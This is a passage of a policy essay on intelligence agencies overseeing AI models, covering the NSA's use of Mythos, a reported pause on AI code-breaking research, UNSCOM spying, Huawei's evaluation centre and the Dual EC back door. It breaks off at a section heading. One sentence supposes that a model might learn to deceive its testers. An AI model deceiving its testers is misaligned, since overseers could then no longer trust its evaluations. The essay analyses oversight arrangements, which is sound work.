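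The evidence about delayed publication is older and concerns a different database, run by the Ministry of State Security. Priscilla Moriuchi and Bill Ladd of Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2017 that this database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, taking 13 days on average compared with 33. But it was slow to publish some dangerous flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The researchers suspected that the ministry was holding these back to assess whether they would be useful in operations. When they looked again in 2018, somebody had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 most delayed entries, which hid the delays. A backlog could explain some of the late entries, but it is unlikely to explain the altered dates.

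It is harder to show that the 2021 rule led to more attacks. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant linked these hackers to the use of 7 such flaws in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. These numbers don't show a steady rise, and they cover only attacks that somebody noticed and traced.

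### The NSA and Mythos

AI models that find security flaws bring the same conflict into AI oversight. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April 2026 that the NSA had Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Most of the other organisations used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but it was unclear at the time what the NSA did with it.

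According to the August account relayed by Defense One, the agency was experimenting with Mythos for both halves of its mission, including testing how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of adversaries such as Iran. The account does not describe an intrusion using Mythos, but an agency has little reason to look for weaknesses in Iranian networks unless it might want to exploit them.

The NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered" under the June order. In judging models, the agency should want strong safeguards against hacking and want makers to fix any flaws that testing reveals. But the agency also uses these models, and that use benefits from missing safeguards and unfixed flaws. Combining the roles has an advantage, because staff who use a model every day on real networks learn more about it than a tester could in a month. However, they may then have reasons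 not to share what they learn.

The NSA's British counterparts have a similar interest but get access differently. According to Axios, they said they could use Mythos through the AI Security Institute. So a civilian tester can also give intelligence services access to a model, although in this arrangement it at least knows which model they are using.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

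The conflict became public in December 2026, over encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed, but they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's "post-quantum" standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

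The NSA had already, on 2 December, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, citing what the AI companies had told the government. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week in which eight technology companies backed the warning while the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The price of bitcoin, which depends on the older kind of encryption, fell sharply.

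Journalists then reported that the NSA had also tried to limit the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had gone on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress, and the administration asked the companies to pause. VandeHei was unsure whether all three did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two unnamed people told Reuters the companies had paused at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October and Google's since November.

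Those sources also described proposed rules that the NSA had shared with the companies. People in the industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of American encryption.

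The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was working with the companies against foreign spies who were targeting them (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). In a longer version of the statement, it said the spies were after the companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). A pause in one field is compatible with its denial, since the companies could continue with everything else.

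VandeHei also makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". This claim is hard to assess because the article names no models. If true, the voluntary scheme in the June order is only part of what happens, and developers face something close to the licensing that the order says it does not create. VandeHei approves of the practice, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

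### Whose encryption was the NSA protecting?

On the favourable reading, the NSA was protecting everyone. The danger is greatest after someone learns how to break a code and before its users replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption only in the first half of 2027, and most organisations are likely to take longer. If Chinese spies stole the research in the meantime, they could attack systems still using the old encryption. The NSA also issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. An agency that cared only about breaking codes would be unlikely to urge the whole country, and in effect the whole world, to adopt stronger ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

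The less favourable reading is based on the NSA's role as America's main code-breaking agency, for which a first look at each new method would be extremely useful. Its call to upgrade does not settle the matter, because new encryption protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later. It can do the same, and its surveillance rules let it keep encrypted messages for as long as it needs to break them. An undisclosed method could therefore let it read years of stored messages, however quickly everybody upgrades. The NSA has also weakened a NIST encryption standard before.

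Both readings can be true, since keeping a method secret stops China from reading old American messages while still letting the NSA read old Chinese ones. The details of the request distinguish the two readings a little better than the motives do. A pause while people upgrade fits the protective reading well if it ends. The reported clearance requirement and first look fit it less well, because the need for them would not obviously disappear once everyone had upgraded, and none of the reports mentions an end date.

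The effects of the pause also depend heavily on whether it stops researchers from testing the replacement codes. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it. In the same week, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. Caputo and colleagues report that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. A later attack might be practical. If the pause covered such work, the public would be moving to new codes that researchers could no longer test with the best available tools.

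Critics also doubt that the restrictions could work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A second source warned that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Supporters of a short pause can fairly answer that even a few months would help defenders, though this is a weak argument for permanent rules.

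Like China's 48-hour rule, the proposed American first look would require a company to show its discovery to an agency that might want to exploit it. The American proposal is much narrower, covering code-breaking rather than every flaw in every product, and it may never become a rule. Outsiders know of it only from unnamed sources, whereas China published its rule.

### Who is told first

Suppose that during a government review, an unreleased AI model finds a way into a popular office firewall. The following table shows who would probably hear about it, and in what order, depending on whether a civilian body or an agency with a dual mission ran the test. The civilian column follows common practice among security researchers, and the dual-mission column follows the 2017 charter.

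| Order | Civilian tester | Agency with a dual mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI developer | The agency's managers, and perhaps the AI developer |
| 2 | The firewall's maker, with a deadline for a repair (often 90 days) | The agency's own hackers and defenders, who assess the flaw's value |
| 3 | The national cyber-defence agency | The other members of the review board |
| 4 | Hospitals, power companies and others at high risk, in confidence | The firewall's maker, if the board decides to disclose; otherwise nobody |
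| 5 | The public, once a repair is ready | The public, once a repair is ready, if the maker was told |

The intelligence services would probably learn of the flaw in either case, through CAISI's task force in the United States or GCHQ's cyber-defence centre in Britain. But with a civilian tester, the firewall's maker would already be working on a repair, and spies could use the flaw only until customers installed that repair. Under the charter, the steps for a disputed flaw can take 20 business days, about four weeks, even if the board decides at once to disclose, so the 30-day review of the model could be nearly over before the maker heard of the flaw.

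The civilian order has weaknesses too. The maker might ignore the report, and a civilian tester might not know that Russian hackers were already using the flaw. The NSA might know, and could warn the victims the same day. A sensible arrangement would let the tester ask the NSA whether hackers are already using a flaw, without giving the agency a chance to stop the report.

For five years, only the government could have told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue. When an AI model finds a software flaw during a test, its developer may also know, because the developer's logs may contain the attack. The developer could then tell the software's maker, unless officials had classified the result or the developer had agreed to stay silent. The June order leaves nondisclosure terms to later agreements, so a developer would be wise to insist on its right to report flaws.

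The encryption case followed neither column exactly. The companies told the NSA and CAISI first, apparently in the summer. Some other companies learned of the discovery before the public got any details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something". British officials also knew of the discovery. In December the public got a warning but not the method. Withholding the method was probably right, since replacing the internet's encryption takes much longer than repairing a firewall.

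Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that old estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered may be too low for AI. If one model can find the flaw in the firewall, another copy of it can too, and a rival's model may find it a few months later. Once the developer releases the model, thousands of customers could use it to look for the same flaw. An agency that had decided to keep the flaw secret would have a reason to want the release delayed, even if the model was safe.

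## Inspectors who spy, and what happens to cooperation

A developer that expects an inspector to use its secrets for other purposes has a reason to reveal fewer of them. An inspection works only if the inspected party believes that the inspector will look only for what both sides agreed on. Otherwise even a party with nothing forbidden will hide something, such as a trade secret or its leader's whereabouts. Concealment then becomes weak evidence of a violation, because compliant parties also have reasons to hide things.

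The clearest failure happened in Iraq in the 1990s, when American spies reportedly used a UN weapons inspection to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. In Britain, by contrast, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei let people vetted by British intelligence read its code for at least a decade.

### How UNSCOM came to depend on spies

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify most of this disarmament, and said the embargo on Iraqi oil would stay in place until Iraq complied.

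UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. This was practical, because few people outside governments can recognise a nerve gas factory, but it meant that some inspectors worked for both UNSCOM and their own governments. During one inspection in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, says he stopped this (Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*).

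Iraq concealed much from inspectors and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. UNSCOM turned to methods closer to spying, which made it more dependent on intelligence agencies. In an operation code-named Shake the Tree, it used commercial scanners to pick up the radios that Iraqi guards used while hiding material. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation but did not control the results. According to Gellman (1999), in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*, Ekeus complained to the director of the CIA in September 1996 that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and had received none of the data.

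Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials described what they learned as a by-product of the inspectors' work. One official argued that the people who protected Saddam Hussein also hid the weapons, so listening for information about one activity meant hearing about the other. That is a fair defence of Shake the Tree, though it doesn't explain why UNSCOM never got the data.

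### The hidden antennas

Gellman describes a second operation, which targeted Iraqi military communications unrelated to forbidden weapons. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas inside that could intercept microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas and had no use for what they picked up. One inspector said the commission had no interest in an army corps's "troop rotation policy".

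The Americans already had Shake the Tree, but an official said they did not want to rely on an international body that might stop operating. The CIA told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, to help make sure that headquarters staff did not interfere. It did not inform Ekeus or Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded him in 1997. Officials considered that discovery could discredit arms control, but they thought it unlikely and the information worth the risk. However, the United States would get all of the information, while UNSCOM, which had no say in the decision, would suffer much of the harm from discovery.

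Discovery was also more likely than they thought. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. British intelligence intercepted the message, and in May 1997 GCHQ asked the NSA for an explanation, which it apparently never got.

This account relies on unnamed officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Butler had said in January 1999 that he never approved help that served one country's purposes. When he heard of the antennas, he reportedly told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Neither man's denial contradicts the story, since the CIA had supposedly hidden the operation from both of them. The White House acknowledged gathering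 intelligence but would not say whether it had deceived UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* A week earlier, a State Department spokesman had dismissed claims of espionage as propaganda for Saddam Hussein. The story is therefore probably broadly right, though nobody has published proof.

### Did spying end the inspections?

Iraq's obstruction began before the eavesdropping. Iraq began hiding weapons programmes in 1991, about five years before anyone installed the antennas. It stopped cooperating with UNSCOM at the end of October 1998, more than two months before newspapers described the eavesdropping. It agreed to cooperate again in November under threat of bombing, but in December Butler reported that it was still obstructing inspectors. He then withdrew them for their safety because American and British air strikes were about to begin, and Iraq did not let them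 back. FAIR, an American media-monitoring group, has criticised a newspaper for repeatedly getting this sequence wrong.

Iraq had been accusing American inspectors of spying since at least 1997, when it expelled them for a time. Western governments could dismiss the accusation as an excuse until early 1999, when part of it turned out to be true. Arms Control Today wrote then that the reports of spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said the UN could not take part in an effort to overthrow a member state. UNSCOM carried out no further inspections in Iraq.

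Obstruction therefore explains the 1998 break better than spying does. Spying helps to explain why the same body could not return, although the bombing would have made a return difficult anyway.

After the 2003 invasion, a team led by Duelfer concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and abandoned its nuclear programme in the years after the Gulf War, so much of what it was hiding in 1998 must have been something else. Some of it was probably old records, and some was bluff, because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. But he also feared for his life, and the inspectors were asking to enter the buildings of the people who guarded him. Fear of espionage may have caused some of the obstruction that the Americans took as evidence of weapons. This is conjecture, since nobody can measure how much each motive contributed.

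### A successor with its own staff

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The UN now employed and paid the inspectors itself, instead of borrowing them from governments that paid their salaries. Blix welcomed tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that information flow only one way, so an agency could suggest a site to search but could not expect the findings in return.

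UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. Iraq usually gave inspectors prompt access, although Blix complained that it volunteered too little information. The new rules may have helped, but the American army gathering on Iraq's borders is a simpler explanation for the access. The rules also gave intelligence agencies less reason to share their best information, because they got nothing back, and agencies couldn't learn from the inspectors which of their tips were wrong.

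### Huawei's code in Banbury

Huawei sold equipment to Britain's main phone companies, and the government worried that China could use it to spy on or disrupt their networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre's staff search Huawei's products and source code for weaknesses. Huawei pays for the centre, according to Verdict.

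The staff of the UK centre that checks Huawei are Huawei employees. In 2013 a parliamentary committee recommended that they work for GCHQ instead. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, rejected the idea because the centre would have lost access. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, so showing their code to outsiders would have been complicated. Instead, GCHQ would lead the selection of the centre's senior staff. All staff also need the level of security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and one recruit who failed the vetting had to leave. The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018.

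An oversight board began work in 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chairs it, and a Huawei executive is its deputy chair. Other members come from government departments and phone companies such as BT and Vodafone. Members try to agree, but GCHQ can make the final decision. Each year auditors from Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre the board oversees.

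The board also published annual reports, which were critical of Huawei. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems the centre found in a year. One mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Programmers had also redefined some "safe" commands to run the unsafe versions, which made the code look better than it was. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted the flaws. Every member of the board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to the report.

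The centre also struggled to show that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into a finished program was so disorderly that in 2018 the centre could not reliably reproduce the result. A year later it had done so for eight products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). AI testers have a similar problem, because a developer can keep training a model after the test and release a different version.

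Huawei accepted all this mainly because it wanted to sell in Britain. The arrangement also protected its secrets fairly well. The source code stayed in a Huawei-owned building that both the government and Huawei's headquarters had approved as secure. Members of the oversight board could not copy or disclose what they received without the owner's written consent, unless the law required it.

### What GCHQ could learn

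These limits applied to documents more than to knowledge. When the centre found a flaw, it told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, as in 2019, it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first. GCHQ, which also hacks foreign networks, therefore learned of flaws in equipment used in 140 countries. The board's terms of reference do not forbid GCHQ from exploiting these flaws abroad, though there is no public evidence that it did.

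Huawei had good reason to worry about spying. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel*, using documents from Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to spy through equipment that Huawei sold to other countries. Huawei still went on cooperating with the NSA's closest partner. A company may therefore tolerate some risk of spying if it gains enough from the inspection and hears about most flaws as soon as the agency does.

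### How the arrangement declined

Cooperation did not keep the British market open for Huawei. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on the company, and the NCSC concluded that Huawei might no longer be able to send products and designs to the centre. The centre had access to them because it was legally part of Huawei, and that status now put its access at risk. Huawei later moved the centre into a separate company. The NCSC also doubted that anyone could vouch for equipment that Huawei had hastily redesigned to avoid American technology. Phone companies must remove Huawei's equipment from British 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued*.

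The public reports stopped as well. The last known one is the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, in which the Board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. A minister decided to shelve the next report, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The government has since ended the oversight committee and says that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. As the UK market closed to Huawei, the company had less to gain from the arrangement, and the government had less need to reassure the public.

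### Why Huawei cooperated and Iraq did not

Huawei's inspectors made their conclusions public, so Huawei could read them. UNSCOM published reports too, but the intelligence from the hidden antennas went only to Washington, so Iraq could not know what the inspection was really collecting. Publication can't prove that an agency is keeping nothing back, but it at least lets the inspected party check that the official work is real and dispute mistakes.

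Huawei also had a market to gain. Iraq had a comparable incentive in principle, because the Security Council had promised to lift the oil embargo once Iraq disarmed. But in March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq then had little reason to believe that honesty would get the embargo lifted.

Finally, Huawei kept physical control of its code, whereas Iraq let UNSCOM's technicians install equipment that sent information out of the sites. Two cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. Huawei also risked only money and secrets, while Saddam Hussein was dealing with a government that wanted to overthrow him. An AI developer's position is much closer to Huawei's.

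### Would foreign developers submit their models?

The best recent evidence concerns American developers and AISI, Britain's civilian tester. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month it had declined to submit one (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). By 11 October the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

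The developers had been voluntarily giving models to AISI for years, so they evidently did not object to a foreign tester as such, even one that works with GCHQ, but their own government did. If the White House hesitated over a close ally's civilian institute, it would be very unlikely to let OpenAI send an unreleased model to a rival's intelligence service.

No foreign developer is publicly known to have submitted an unreleased model to the American review that the NSA helps to run. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as covering advanced American models. Whether a foreign developer would submit one is a matter of conjecture. The question matters mostly for closed models, since the NSA can test open-weight ones without asking the developer.

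A European developer that wanted American government contracts might accept something like the Banbury centre, with cleared staff on its own payroll using its own computers. It would have more to lose than Huawei did, because a model's weights are nearly the whole product, whereas someone who copies a base station's source code still has to build and sell base stations. A Chinese developer with a closed model would probably refuse an NSA test, and its government would probably forbid one anyway.

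### Would other governments accept the results?

AI institutes already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to AISI (2026). China is not a member. The network has published a document on best practice and run joint tests of AI models. AISI lists every member except the United States as a participant in the third joint testing exercise, which dealt with AI agents.

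The exercises are meant to make the institutes' methods more alike, but they do not commit any government to accept another's conclusions. The September request suggests that the White House did not consider a British test a substitute for its own. CAISI, the American member, said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). That is normal for a government body, but it gives other members a reason to check American results themselves.

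Other governments can repeat a test when an institute publishes its method, as AISI did for its hardest hacking test, but they cannot repeat the NSA's classified test. Close allies might see the details through intelligence channels, but Kenya probably would not. Governments outside those channels would probably take an NSA warning about a model seriously, since they lose little by being careful. They have less reason to trust a favourable verdict from an agency that also hacks.

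Huawei's own representatives had agreed to the reports on the company, so readers did not have to trust GCHQ alone. The United States still imposed sanctions on Huawei, despite Britain's judgement that it could manage the risk.

### Incident reports and candid logs

On 9 October 2026 the White House's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If the reports also go to intelligence agencies, a company may worry that an honest account of a break-in will reveal its customers' names or a flaw that an agency would like to keep for its own use.

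No public evidence yet shows that giving AI oversight powers to security and intelligence agencies has made anyone less candid. Aviation regulators have long feared a similar loss of candour, so American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. But pilots mainly fear losing their licences, so their example is a stronger argument for keeping reports away from bodies that can punish than for keeping them away from intelligence agencies.

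The effect would also probably be stronger on engineers' notes than on automatic logs. A computer logs an AI agent's commands the same way whoever may read them later, though the company can decide to log less or delete the logs sooner. But an engineer who suspects that a model has learned to deceive its testers might mention it in a phone call instead of writing it down, and an investigator would then find the most important doubt missing from the file. This is a guess about AI companies, but lawyers already advise employees to be similarly careful about what they write down in case of a lawsuit.

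The strongest evidence against this worry is that Anthropic and OpenAI told the NSA about their encryption findings, apparently without a legal order. But the next company to make such a discovery will know about the reported request to pause the research, and may wait longer before telling the agency.

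## Placing oversight in a separate body: what the record shows

Governments can try to avoid these conflicts by giving AI oversight to a body that does not also spy, hack or police. The degree of organisational separation varies.

The mildest form of separation is a separate staff within one agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre defends networks while other GCHQ staff break into them, and both groups answer to the same director. A separate agency goes further because it has its own head and budget. But if both agencies answer to one minister, that minister can settle any dispute between them in private. If they answer to different ministers, a serious dispute has to go to the president or prime minister, and more people will hear about it.

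Establishing the body by statute gives it further protection. Officials who set up a testing body without legislation can also merge it, move it or order it to stop publishing, as US officials ordered CAISI to do. If the legislature has assigned the task by law, the government generally needs a new law to reassign it.

The closest precedent for AI oversight is American computer security, because it involved the same two institutions, NIST and the NSA. By 1988 NIST had its own staff, director and statute, and reported to a different cabinet secretary from the NSA. The NSA still persuaded it to adopt a standard that the NSA could probably break.

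### From the NSA to NIST, 1984 to 1988

In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive on computer security, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It covered both classified information and "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. Including the second kind made sense because a foreign spy can sometimes work out a secret by combining many facts that are harmless on their own.

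The directive made the NSA's director the national manager for computer security, with authority to "review and approve all standards" in the field. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, needed a steering group's approval to issue computer security standards. The secretaries of state, defense and the treasury sat on that group with the director of central intelligence, but the commerce secretary, who was responsible for the bureau, did not. The NSA's director served as the group's executive secretary.

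An NSA official later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*. A second directive, from the national security adviser John Poindexter, extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government.

Congress responded with the Computer Security Act, which became law in January 1988. It made the bureau responsible for standards to protect sensitive unclassified information in federal computers, and limited the NSA to giving technical advice. The president could still overrule a standard but could not delegate that power. He also had to notify two congressional committees and publish a notice. Anyone who wanted to weaken a standard to help intelligence work would therefore have had to do it publicly.

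### The 1989 agreement

In March 1989 the heads of the NSA and NIST signed an agreement on how to carry out the act. News reports such as the Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) presented it as a way to protect government computers better. The agreement set up a working group with three people from each agency. Before NIST told the public about any security technique it planned to develop, the group had to check that the technique was consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, who could then refer it to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until it was resolved.

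The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought this gave the NSA more than the advisory role in the act. Its representative, Socolar (1989), told a House subcommittee in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum of Understanding* that the president could now block a standard before NIST issued it, without notifying Congress. NIST answered that the review covered only new research projects. Socolar objected that the NSA could still hold up research that NIST considered necessary.

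NSA officials said in the agency's defence that an objection under the act would come too late, because the technology would already be "out" once NIST had published a proposed technique, according to OTA's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study by Congress's technology research office. They were right that nobody can take back a published method. But their solution moved such disputes from a public process, in which the president took responsibility, to a small group that met largely in secret.

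NIST was also in a weak position to argue with the NSA. In 1988 it had 17 full-time computer security staff and about $1 million from Congress for their work. Both figures rose sharply the next year. But OTA found that from 1990 on, other agencies provided 30 to 40% of the money. Most of that came from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) concluded that NIST was following the NSA's lead on some standards despite the act. One example was public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. NIST began work on a standard for it in 1982 but stopped at the NSA's request. NIST tried again in 1989, after Congress had passed the act, and its members of the working group initially preferred RSA, a well-known method that can encrypt a message and prove who sent it. In 1991 NIST instead proposed an NSA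 method that could prove who sent a message but not keep it secret. GAO attributed the omission to the concerns of the NSA and the FBI.

### How the Dual EC back door works

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A computer collects a little true randomness, for example from tiny variations in its hardware, and stretches it into many numbers with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later numbers, so the generator's output must not reveal it.

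Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) is a random bit generator that the NSA designed. It uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a rule for multiplying such a point by a whole number *s*. The multiplication is easy to compute, but someone who knows only P and the result has no practical way to find *s*.

From its state *s*, the generator calculates two points, *s*Q and *s*P. It outputs most of the digits of *s*Q's horizontal coordinate and uses *s*P's horizontal coordinate as its next state. An outsider who sees the output can reconstruct *s*Q but cannot use it to calculate *s* or *s*P.

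But suppose that whoever chose the constants picked a secret number *d* and set P equal to *d*Q. That person can multiply the reconstructed point by *d*:

*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P

The result reveals the generator's next state, and so everything it will produce from then on. The generator leaves out 16 binary digits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. To anyone without *d*, the generator seems as secure as before. Nobody can tell by looking at P and Q whether their author kept such a number.

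The attack works on ordinary internet traffic because a website setting up an encrypted connection sends some random numbers openly and uses others as secrets. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe an experiment in which they and several colleagues replaced the constants in real encryption software with a pair whose *d* they knew. With 16 processors, they needed at most about 2.4 seconds to break a connection that used one version of RSA Security's BSAFE. Most of the other attacks took between one and three hours.

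### How Dual EC became a standard

NIST and the NSA wrote the random-number standards together, partly through an industry committee. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, emailed Don Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that it was essentially the public half of a random private key. Generating Q another way would have made it much harder for the NSA to know a secret number like *d*, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

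The committee learned of the possible back door in 2005. The following year, academic cryptographers showed that Dual EC's output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it anyway. The obvious repair was to leave out more digits of each output. It later emerged that this would also have closed the back door. The NSA said the repair was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

NIST published the standard in June 2006 with Dual EC as one of its four generators. An appendix explained how users could generate their own constants, but a product that did so could not get the certificate it needed for government use. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a public conference. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and it kept Dual EC in the standard.

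The matter went no further until September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The documents described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. According to the *New York Times*, they appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE. By then, more than 50 certified products included Dual EC.

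Nobody has published *d*, so the back door remains unproven. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the case for NIST, considered a back door "highly likely". Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive branch, gave a more innocent account in 2014, saying the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. This is hard to reconcile with the agency paying a company to make it the default. If George is right that the NSA's defensive staff asked for Dual EC, keeping defenders and code-breakers in separate branches did not protect the public either.

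### What NIST changed

NIST told people to stop using Dual EC in September 2013 and removed it from a new draft of the standard in April 2014. It also asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate with help from seven experts, including Felten. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and run more open competitions. The committee thought NIST could keep asking for the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge and reject it.

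In reply, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless a law prevented it. It also directed another $6 million to cryptography, created an appeals procedure and began to revise its agreement with the NSA. A 2010 version of that agreement had apparently dropped the rule that NIST must wait while the two agencies argued, but kept the joint review before publication.

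The changes also covered authorship. The Dual EC standard had listed only NIST employees as authors, so readers could not tell that the NSA had written part of it. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, said that NIST would now name NSA authors and would consider an NSA algorithm only after public analysis. But Kelsey thought such procedures were "mostly" not enough without more expertise and a change of culture. Since 2002 the law has directed NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA, so NIST could not simply stop working with the NSA.

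NIST's later work on post-quantum encryption suggests that the reforms had some effect. In 2016 it invited anyone to submit new methods, and cryptographers around the world spent years attacking the entries. They broke several, including one that had reached the final round, before NIST published its first standards in 2024. NIST had used a similar competition around 2000 to choose AES, its main encryption standard, so it already knew how to run one when it accepted Dual EC.

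### Was lack of expertise the problem?

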